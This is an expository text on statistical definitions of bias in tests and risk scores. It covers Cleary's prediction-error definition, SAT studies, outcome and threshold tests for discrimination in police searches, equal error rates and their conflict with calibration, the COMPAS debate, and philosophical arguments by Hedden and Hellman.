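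A score can fail this test even if it doesn't use group membership. COMPAS, the risk program discussed earlier, scored Broward County defendants without using their sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, and men with the same score more than 60 per cent of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. The score therefore overstated women's risk, and a judge who applied one cut-off to everyone would have detained some women who were less dangerous than men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. On the ground-truth view, removing a bias can require using group membership, which other definitions of bias forbid.

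### Test scores and later grades

The oldest formal definition of test bias uses the same comparison. T. Anne Cleary worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, and set out the definition in a report, *Test Bias* (1966), and then in a journal article of 1968. An analyst takes students' test scores and their later college grades, and fits one straight line to everyone together:

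predicted grade = a + b × test score

The analyst then compares each group's actual grades with the line. If the line predicts a grade of 3.0 for students who scored 1200, but women with that score average 3.1, the line underpredicts women's grades at that score. The test is biased for a group if the line makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for its members. If the groups' grades fall on the same line, the test is unbiased, even when their average scores differ.

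Cleary applied this to the SAT, the American college admissions test, with samples of Black and white students at three colleges. At two colleges in the east, the lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed significantly, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the SAT at that college was slightly biased in their favour.

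Later studies are much larger. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, examined 223,858 first-year students at 171 colleges for the College Board, which owns the test. They fitted a separate line at each college and averaged the errors for each group. In the table, a positive error means the SAT predicted higher grades than the students earned.

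| Group | Average SAT score | Average first-year grade | Mean error of the SAT's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1165 | 3.11 | −0.12 |
| Men | 1215 | 2.91 | +0.16 |
| Asian students | 1278 | 3.17 | −0.02 |
| White students | 1206 | 3.12 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic students | 1126 | 2.84 | +0.04 |
| Black students | 1076 | 2.68 | +0.13 |

Under both families of definitions, the test is biased against women, because they score 50 points lower than men and the test also underrates them. If bias means unequal outcomes, the test is also biased against Black students, who score 130 points lower than white students. But under Cleary's definition it is slightly biased in Black students' favor, because it slightly overrates them.

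The errors are small. With high-school grades added to the prediction, they shrink to +0.10 for Black students and −0.09 for women, and Marini and colleagues found only one group, 319 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, whose error reached the usual threshold for a small effect. Predictions from high-school grades alone are too high for Black students by 0.18, so dropping the SAT would not reduce the error for them. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, also found that test scores did not underpredict the grades of less advantaged students at some of the most selective American colleges.

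The cause of these errors is less clear. *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* followed New York City students who finished public high school in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. After accounting for school characteristics, the researchers found no difference in prediction errors by race among students from the same school. Overprediction was associated with schools with larger shares of Black or Hispanic students. The mean error for a racial group can therefore be real but provide little evidence about how the test treats two students from the same school.

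### From a calibrated score to a decision

Decisions made with a calibrated score can still have a nonzero mean error. If the employer in the running example hires everyone with a score above 0.5, it hires 60 people from A and 20 from B. In each group, 70 per cent of those hired are qualified, but the number hired is ten more than the number qualified in A and ten fewer in B. The outcome gap is 0.40, twice the difference in base rates. The employer also hires 42 of A's 50 qualified applicants but only 14 of B's 30.

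The psychologist Robert Thorndike raised this objection to Cleary's definition in the 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell explain that Thorndike wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. Here the ratio is 1.2 in A and 0.67 in B. To meet Thorndike's standard by hiring 50 people from A and 30 from B, the employer would have to turn away ten A applicants with scores of 0.7 and hire ten B applicants with scores of 0.2. On average, it would lose seven qualified people and gain two.

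In 1971 another psychologist, Richard Darlington, showed that the conflict depends on how well the test predicts success. He measured each relationship by a correlation, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. For the test to be unbiased in Cleary's sense, its scores must have a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 with group membership, whereas Thorndike's definition requires 0.2. (Hutchinson and Mitchell believe the formula for Cleary's definition needs the variables to follow a joint normal distribution.) The worse the test predicts success, the larger the difference between groups it must show to be unbiased under Cleary's definition. The two definitions agree only when the test predicts success perfectly or the groups do not differ in success.

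This result is uncomfortable for defenders of Cleary's definition. Their best reply is that both people in each comparison have a claim to the job, but the applicant with a 70 per cent chance has the stronger one. To close the extra gap without passing over anyone with better prospects, the employer would need a better test.

### The outcome test

Auditors often have no scores to check, since an employer may rely on interviews and a police officer on a driver's manner. The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that doesn't need scores, which Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) describe in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. An auditor looks only at the people the decision-maker selected and measures how often they succeeded. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally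 reliable Black applicants. The auditor doesn't need to know who applied or what the bank knew about them, so the test avoids the dispute over which people to count in a selection rate.

The theory behind the test is a claim about cut-offs. Suppose an employer gains g from a good hire and loses c from a bad one. If an applicant's chance of success is p, hiring pays when p × g is at least (1 − p) × c, which means

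p ≥ c / (g + c)

If a bad hire costs as much as a good hire brings in, the cut-off is a 50 per cent chance of success. If it costs three times as much, the cut-off is 75 per cent. The formula doesn't include the applicant's group, so an employer who cares only about performance will use one cut-off for everyone. The people it hires right at the cut-off will then succeed equally often in each group. Becker counted an employer as discriminating if it set a higher cut-off for one group and gave up profit as a result.

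The cut-off has to apply to the chance of success, and a cut-off on a test score may not be equivalent. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes an employer who sets a minimum test score for men and one for women, and defines discrimination as a difference between the two. This works if a given score implies the same chance of success for men and women. If the test underrates women, as the SAT does, an employer who requires the same score of everyone demands a higher chance of success from women.

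### Averages and margins

Becker's theory is about the success rate of people at the cut-off, but an auditor usually sees only the success rate of everyone above it, which can be very different. A new pool with 100 candidates from each group and one cut-off of 50 per cent can illustrate this.

| | A: stronger half | A: weaker half | B: stronger half | B: weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
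| Chance of success | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Hired? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expected successes among those hired | 45 | – | 30 | – |

A's hires succeed 90 per cent of the time and B's 60 per cent. An auditor using the outcome test would conclude that the employer was lenient towards B, although the employer held everyone to the same standard. The averages differ because A's strong candidates are far above the cut-off and B's are only a little above it. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem, because the people well inside the margin determine the average.

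The same problem can hide discrimination. Suppose the employer requires a 50 per cent chance of success from A's candidates and 70 per cent from B's. A has 25 candidates with a 90 per cent chance and 25 with a 60 per cent chance, and B has 25 at 75 per cent and 25 at 60. The employer hires all 50 from A and the best 25 from B, and both groups of hires succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. Yet it has rejected 25 people from B whose chances were as good as those of 25 people it hired from A.

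Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the simple test in a 2001 study of police searching vehicles for contraband such as drugs. A group faces discrimination when officers search its members on weaker evidence, so a lower success rate, or hit rate, suggests discrimination. Their argument, as Simoiu and colleagues summarise it, is that drivers respond to the police. Suppose a search is worth an officer's time if the chance of finding something is at least 10 per cent. If one kind of driver carries contraband more often than that, officers will search those drivers more, and some of them will stop carrying it. This continues until every kind of driver whom officers search has a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband. The average hit rate then equals the cut-off, so comparing hit rates is enough to test for discrimination.

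This solution is ingenious, but it makes strong assumptions about drivers. Engel and Tillyer objected in 2008 that it requires drivers and officers to act rationally and every driver to know the exact probability of being searched. It also predicts that officers cannot find any visible sign that one searched driver is more likely than another to be carrying contraband. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) cites research that finds the key assumption inconsistent with the evidence.

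### Estimating the standard itself

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the cut-offs directly. Their threshold test assumes that each stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, that officers search whenever this probability exceeds a cut-off for the driver's race, and that a search finds contraband with that probability. It also assumes that the probabilities in each group follow a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve described by its average and spread.

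However, different curves and cut-offs can produce the same data. In one of their invented examples, officers search 71 per cent of red drivers and find contraband in 39 per cent of those searches, while for blue drivers the figures are 64 and 44 per cent. Officers seem harsher on red drivers by either measure, and they would be if the cut-offs were 30 per cent for red drivers and 35 for blue. But the same figures could arise with cut-offs of 30 for red and 25 for blue, if guilty and innocent drivers were easier to tell apart in the blue group. Officers would then be harsher on blue drivers.

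To choose between such explanations, the researchers analyzed many police departments together and assumed that the curve for each race in each department combines an effect of race with an effect of department. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this assumption reduces the number of unknown quantities from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. They applied the method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina.

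| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated cut-offs differ by a factor of two. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16 per cent of searches of Black drivers and 13 per cent of searches of white drivers, which on the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. But the estimated cut-offs there were 6 per cent for Black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues say it is hard to know which test is right in Raleigh, but they offer a plausible explanation for the hit rates. Stops of Black drivers there were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based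 on an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches find contraband unusually often.

The threshold test also has weaknesses. If officers need less evidence at night and stop more Black drivers then, the test will show a lower cut-off for Black drivers even though officers treat everyone alike at any given hour. Its estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the curves. Goel, one of the test's inventors, repeats this criticism with Gaebler. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied the test to stops across the United States, and *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) made it quicker to run.

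Other researchers looked for evidence about people at the margin. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang did so for bail decisions in 2018, using courts' roughly random assignment of cases to judges. As a hiring example, suppose two interviewers each see 100 similar applicants. The stricter one passes 40, of whom 32 succeed, and the more lenient one passes 50, of whom 36 succeed. If the lenient interviewer passes everyone the strict one would, the ten extra people produced four extra successes, so applicants near the margin succeed about 40 per cent of the time. An auditor can repeat this calculation for each group and compare the success rates. The method is persuasive, but it needs random assignment and records of who made each decision.

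Gaebler and Goel's remedy uses only two numbers per group, the selection rate and the success rate. They conclude that an employer holds B to a higher standard only if it hires B's applicants less often than A's and B's hires succeed more often than A's. Suppose the employer's cut-off for B is no higher than its cut-off for A. If B's applicants are the stronger group, the employer will hire them at least as often as A's. If they are the weaker group, B's hires will succeed no more often than A's. Either way, one of the two conditions fails, so when both hold, the cut-off for B must be higher.

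The proof assumes that the ratio of B's applicants to A's always rises, or always falls, as the chance of success increases. Roughly, this means that people in each group are equally hard to judge. The hiring example with chances of 90, 60 and 30 per cent breaks this assumption, since the candidates with a 60 per cent chance are all from B and those with a 90 per cent chance are all from A. If A had 40 strong candidates instead of 50, the employer would hire A's less often than B's (40 per cent against 50), and A's hires would succeed more often (90 per cent against 60). Under the rule, this would count as discrimination against A, although the employer used the same 50 per cent cut-off for everyone.

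Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on loans, law students' chances of passing the bar exam, reoffending and police searches. It held approximately in all four, and in simulations built from those data the rule was almost always right when it was conclusive. They then applied the rule to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The simple outcome test suggested bias against white people, compared with Black people, at about a third of the agencies.

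The rule does not measure how much discrimination there is, and it often gives no answer when base rates are far apart. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) applies it to the peer review of research papers, comparing papers with the same average reviewer score. The official who decides also reads the paper, the full reviews and the authors' replies, so a gap in acceptance might reflect something in them that the score leaves out. The researchers therefore infer a higher bar only when a group's papers are accepted less often and the accepted ones turn out better. When the two tests disagree, the researchers treat the evidence as insufficient and do not infer that the bars were equal.

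### Accurate scores that leave things out

All these methods take the decision-maker's information as given. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could exploit this. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, but Black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods where defaults are more common. A bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants can score everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. The scores are calibrated, because Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often. The bank can then use them to reject nearly all its Black applicants, including many who would repay. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people because of where they live.

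The statistics would reveal little in the running example. Among B's applicants, 20 have a score of 0.7 and 80 have a score of 0.2. Suppose the employer ignores the information that distinguishes them and gives all 100 the group's average, 0.3. Exactly 30 per cent of them are qualified, so the score is still accurate for the people who have it, and the mean error for B is still zero. But with the cut-off at 0.5, the employer now hires nobody from B instead of 20 people, 14 of them qualified. An auditor could not use the outcome test either, because B has no hires whose success could be measured.

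Making a risk score less precise moves people's scores towards their group's average, so it can help or hurt the group depending on which side of the cut-off that average falls. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which white defendants' average risk is below the level at which a judge would detain someone. If every white defendant received the average score, judges would release them all, including the dangerous ones, while still detaining Black defendants using detailed scores. The scores would remain calibrated. Designers can cause the same harm by accident if they leave out a useful predictor.

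Two groups can therefore have equal mean errors but unequal precision, as they would if a screener picked A's 50 qualified applicants without a mistake but drew its 30 from B by lottery. The differences in real tests are smaller. Marini and colleagues found that SAT scores and high-school grades together had a correlation of 0.62 with white students' first-year grades and 0.52 with Black students'. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in grades that the predictors account for, about 38 per cent for white students and 27 per cent for Black students.

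Such comparisons need care because colleges admit students partly by their scores. This narrows the range of scores among those who enrol and weakens the correlation between scores and grades, perhaps more in one group than another. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* illustrates this problem and a second one, that grades are not strictly comparable because students take different courses. Marini and colleagues corrected for the narrowed range. They also note that two groups can have different correlations and still share one prediction line, because one group varies more than the other.

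How to classify a less precise score depends on why it is less precise. An employer that discards what it knows about B's applicants is treating them worse, and Gaebler and Goel suggest that a marked difference in how well decision-makers can judge two groups may itself be a reason to ask whether the decision-makers are ignoring something. An employer that has tried and failed to find an equally good test for B has no systematic error to correct, but strong applicants from B are still less likely to stand out than equally strong applicants from A.

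## Bias as unequal error rates

Even when a score is equally accurate for everyone, qualified people in one group can be much less likely to be selected than qualified people in another. When the employer in the running example hired everyone with a calibrated score above 0.5, it hired 42 of A's 50 qualified applicants but only 14 of B's 30. Some researchers treat this difference as the bias. Like Cleary, they treat the labels as the truth, but they measure bias as a departure from equal error rates among people with the same true status.

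Two rates express the idea. With Ŷ = 1 for selection and Y = 1 for a qualified applicant, they are

true positive rate (TPR) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1)

false positive rate (FPR) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

The TPR is the share of qualified applicants who get the job, and the FPR is the share of unqualified applicants who get it. The false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the employer rejects, is one minus the TPR. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro defined "equal opportunity" as groups having the same TPR, and "equalized odds" as groups having the same TPR and the same FPR. The employer above meets neither condition, because its TPRs for the two groups are 0.84 and 0.47 and its FPRs are 0.36 and 0.09.

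### Errors that the other measures miss

The case for comparing error rates is easiest to see with the careless and malicious employers who got past the other definitions.

| Employer | Test the employer passes | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 40 qualified people from A and draws 40 names from B by lottery | Statistical parity | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Picks all 50 qualified people from A and draws 30 names from B by lottery | Mean error of zero in each group | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
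| Uses the calibrated score for A, but gives everyone in B the group's average of 0.3 | Calibration | 0.84 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Each employer treats qualified applicants from B worse than those from A. It hires a smaller share of them, so its true positive rate (TPR) is lower for B. To calculate TPRs, an auditor needs a label for whether each applicant is qualified, including those the employer rejected, while an outcome test needs labels only for the people hired.

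The perfect screener has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so it has no bias on this definition, but it still fails statistical parity because it selects 50 people from A and 30 from B. More generally, a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If the groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting B's rate from A's gives

outcome gap = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR)

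In the running example, the gap is 0.20 × (TPR − FPR). It disappears only if TPR equals FPR, meaning qualified applicants are no more likely to get the job than unqualified ones, as in a lottery over all 200 applicants.

### Why the measures conflict

Predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who are truly positive, has a fixed relationship with the two error rates. In a group of N people, pN are truly positive. The screener selects a share TPR of them, which makes TPR × pN true positives. For every PPV true positives there are 1 − PPV false positives, so the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative gives

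FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied risk scores for criminal defendants and published an equation relating these error rates to base rates. It implies that if two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and true positive rate, their false positive rates generally have to differ.

Suppose the employer's screener has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups. For A, the FPR is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20. For B, it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.086. The employer hires 40 qualified and ten unqualified applicants from A, and 24 qualified and six unqualified applicants from B. A fifth of the hires from each group are unqualified, but B has a lower FPR because it has fewer unqualified hires and more unqualified applicants (70 instead of 50).

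Which group this difference hurts depends on the setting. In hiring, a false positive helps the applicant, so the unqualified people in A benefit. In a criminal court, a false positive may be a harmless person whom a judge keeps in jail, so the difference hurts the group with the higher base rate.

The employer can choose to equalise other pairs of measures, but at a price.

| Measures that are equal | Hired from A | Hired from B | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | PPV (A, B) |
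|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and TPR | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified | 24 qualified, 6 unqualified | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.086 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| TPR and FPR | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified | 24 qualified, 14 unqualified | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.63 |
| PPV and FPR | 20 qualified, 5 unqualified | 28 qualified, 7 unqualified | 0.40, 0.93 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.80 |

When error rates are equal, 37 per cent of the hires from group B cannot do the job, compared with 20 per cent of those from group A. Keeping the positive predictive value (the share of hires who can do the job) equal as well as the false positive rate means turning away 30 of group A's 50 qualified applicants.

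The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the screener never makes a mistake. The equation also allows an exception when the screener makes mistakes but selects nobody unqualified. An employer who hires 40 qualified people from A, 24 from B and nobody unqualified has a PPV of 1, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, although it has missed 16 qualified people. A stricter comparison would also include the people it rejected. Ten of the 60 rejected from A were qualified (17 per cent), compared with six of the 76 from B (8 per cent), so rejection is weaker evidence that someone is unqualified in A than in B.

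*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who are truly positive have the same average score in each group, and that people who are truly negative do too.

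The proof is short. Let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x the average score of unqualified ones, and suppose both are the same in A and B. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. For the running example, this gives one equation per group:

A: 50x + 50y = 50

B: 70x + 30y = 30

The first equation gives x = 1 − y. Substituting this into the second gives 70 − 40y = 30, so y = 1 and x = 0, which is a perfect score. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many scores would satisfy them, including a useless one that is identical for everybody. The calibrated score from the running example is neither perfect nor useless, and its averages differ between the groups. Qualified applicants average 0.62 in A and 0.43 in B, while unqualified applicants average 0.38 in A and 0.24 in B.

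The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human interviewers as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of this mathematics was a response to a public argument about COMPAS, the risk program that Northpointe sold to American courts. In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said that supervision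 agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

The table gives their counts. "Reoffended" here means that police arrested the person for a new crime within two years, which is a flawed measure of whether they committed one.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
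| Had a higher-risk score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |
| All who had a higher-risk score | 2,174 of 3,696 (58.8%) | 854 of 2,454 (34.8%) |
| All who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the error rates in the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge, citing the predictive values in the third row. Defendants with higher-risk scores were rearrested at about the same rate in each group, though the rate was slightly higher for Black defendants. The company described the unequal errors as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups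 whose scores differ.

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same counts by different totals. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and compared their COMPAS scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and compared how many reoffended. The totals are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in its reply to Northpointe, writing that 45 per cent of Black defendants with higher-risk scores had been misclassified. The correct figure is 37 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for white defendants. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent had received higher-risk scores.

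A second mistake is in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which claims that a white defendant with a higher-risk score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In ProPublica's own counts, Black defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at a higher rate than white defendants with them. The claim was based on the likelihood ratio, TPR divided by FPR, which was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. This ratio measures how much a higher-risk score raises a group's odds of reoffending, and white defendants had a lower base rate.

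Chouldechova's equation shows how much of the difference in FPRs comes from the base rates. Black defendants' FPR was 1.91 times that of white defendants, which is the product of three ratios: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from Black defendants' higher TPR, and 0.85 from their slightly better predictive value. Northpointe was therefore right that a large difference would remain even if COMPAS had the same predictive value and TPR for both races. But the factor of 1.38 arises because a single cut-off catches 72 per cent of Black reoffenders and 52 per cent of white ones, which is not a consequence of the base rates alone.

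The gap identity gives a similar answer. The shares with higher-risk scores differ by 0.24, of which 0.12 is the difference in base rates and 0.12 is a difference in mean errors. With a cut-off at 5, COMPAS classified more Black defendants as higher risk than went on to reoffend. For white defendants, it classified fewer. The calibrated hiring score showed the same pattern with its cut-off at 0.5.

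The disparity also persisted in several checks. Northpointe objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, the number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

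*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its data set, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. Extra reoffenders make their group larger without necessarily changing the share of it with low scores. Predictive values are calculated over both groups together, so adding reoffenders changes them.

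Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates would affect sentences. Suppose a judge adds one year to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk score. Among people who will not reoffend, the average added time would differ between the races by one year multiplied by the difference in FPRs. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants would get about two and a half months more, even if the scores were equally predictive for both races. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

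### The same conflict in the 1970s

Psychologists who studied tests had reached this point 45 years earlier. Thorndike thought that a definition based on individuals' predicted success would always conflict with one based on the groups' success rates. In 1971, Darlington compared Thorndike's definition with Cleary's and two others. The table adds the two others to the earlier example, in which success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. It shows how strongly the scores may be correlated with group membership under each definition.

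| Definition | Formula | Correlation between score and group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No link between score and group among people who are equally successful | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No link between score and group at all | 0 | 0 |

The third definition is a forerunner of equal error rates, and the fourth of statistical parity, though Hutchinson and Mitchell note that these matches are also exact only for normally distributed variables. If the test's correlation with success falls to 0.25, Cleary's definition allows test scores to have a correlation of 0.8 with group membership, while the third allows only 0.05. The first three definitions agree only in the two exceptional cases that Kleinberg and colleagues found again in 2016. Darlington described Thorndike's definition as a midpoint between the other two and warned that "a compromise may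 end up satisfying nobody".

Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, gave the clearest defence of equal error rates from this period. Her 1972 report, *Bias in Selection*, compared six definitions and recommended a new one, under which a selection procedure is fair if people who would succeed have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Computer scientists now call this condition equal opportunity. Cole argued that definitions like Cleary's mainly serve the employer or college. If a test predicts poorly for one group, fewer members of that group score high enough for the institution to be confident that they will succeed, so it rejects good applicants because the test is weak.

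Meeting Cole's condition with a weak test can mean hiring more unqualified people or rejecting more qualified ones. In the running example, an employer using the calibrated score hires 84 per cent of A's qualified applicants and 47 per cent of B's. To reach 84 per cent for B, the employer would have to hire about 56 more people from B with scores of 0.2, and about 45 of them would be unable to do the job. It could instead lower A's figure to 47 per cent by turning away about 27 people from A with scores of 0.7, of whom 19 are qualified. Cole's criticism of the test is still sound, but changing the cut-offs is a poor substitute for improving the test.

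Petersen and Novick considered equal TPRs and FPRs together in 1976, in a measurement journal's special issue on bias in selection. They thought group definitions were unworkable and proposed that institutions state how much they value each outcome, including wider opportunity, and then maximise the total value. Robert Linn wrote in the same year that each definition reflected values that researchers should discuss openly. Work on such definitions then largely stopped. In 2001, Cole wrote that the research had produced no generally accepted way to tell whether a test is fair.

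The American aviation regulator had to choose a definition of fairness when it was required to show that its training programme for air traffic controllers was fair. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (Lewis, 1979) compared Thorndike's ratio, equal TPRs and equal predictive value on 100 simulated samples of 1,000 trainees, and found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of them. This result was likely because Lewis drew the minority group at random from the same population as everyone else. The base rates were therefore equal apart from chance, and the definitions agree when base rates are equal. Lewis pointed out that real groups often differ in education and experience, and concluded that the choice of definition depends on the agency's goals.

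Test makers still use one version of the idea when they check individual questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. They usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so the method can find an unusual question but not a test that is unfair throughout.

Computer scientists have not agreed on a definition either. In the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) reports that researchers have proposed dozens in the past decade, and that the lack of agreement slows the use of fairer systems.

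### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these definitions fail as requirements of fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with its exact chance of landing heads printed on it. A program reports the printed number as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above one half. Hedden concludes that the program is perfectly fair, since nobody could make a better prediction and it ignores which room a person is in.

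Suppose each room has 100 people, each with one coin. In room A, 50 coins have a 90 per cent chance of heads and 50 have a 10 per cent chance. In room B, 50 have a 60 per cent chance and 50 have a 40 per cent chance.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 45 of 50 (0.90) | 30 of 50 (0.60) |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 (0.10) | 20 of 50 (0.40) |
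| Predictive value | 45 of 50 (0.90) | 30 of 50 (0.60) |

The error rates and predictive values differ even though the base rates are the same. If the program is fair, then fairness requires neither equal error rates nor equal predictive values. Calibration holds, since 60 per cent of the coins with a score of 0.6 land heads in each group. Hedden therefore argues that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups is plausibly a requirement. The example is compatible with calibration being required but doesn't prove that it is.

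Ordinary decisions can have the same structure. In de Raaij's example, a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 75 per cent. One group's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and another's between 50 and 100. The bank refuses 56 per cent of the people in the first group who would have repaid, and about 40 per cent of those in the second, although it applies the same rule to everybody. This is the infra-marginality problem again. Error rates, like the success rates in an outcome test, depend on both the cut-off and how a group is spread around it.

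Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the coin analogy fails for most real predictions. The number on a coin is a fact about that coin, but a hiring program scores an applicant based on how similar people performed. Whether an applicant from B gets a 0.2 or a 0.7 depends on whose records the designers collected and which features they measured. The paper concludes that group measures may still be necessary for fairness when predictions about a person rest on data about others.

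This reply shows why Hedden's verdict about the coins doesn't automatically apply to hiring. The program in the coin example has all the relevant information, whereas an applicant from B can complain that the employer should have had more, especially if the employer could have found a better test and didn't look for one. But that complaint is about the poor information, and the unequal error rates are evidence for it. If the employer had used the best information anyone could obtain and some difference in error rates remained, Viganò and colleagues would need a further argument that the difference was unfair.

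Hedden's argument also concerns predictions, not what people do with them. Someone can accept that the program predicts the coins fairly and still object to jailing everyone whose coin it predicts will land heads, because more innocent people from room B would go to jail.

### Hellman's error ratio

The law professor Deborah Hellman builds on that distinction in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Equal predictive value ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, so it bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant. Hellman argues that fairness usually concerns how people act, so predictive value is the wrong measure of it. She looks instead at the error ratio, the number of false positives divided by the number of false negatives.

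For COMPAS, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is 805/532, or 1.5, for Black defendants and 349/461, or 0.76, for white defendants. A court that uses a risk score has to decide how many harmless people it is willing to detain to avoid releasing one dangerous person. If it accepts a higher ratio for one group than for another, it may be giving less weight to the first group's freedom. Hellman holds that different ratios are a good reason to suspect unfairness, though they aren't unfair in themselves.

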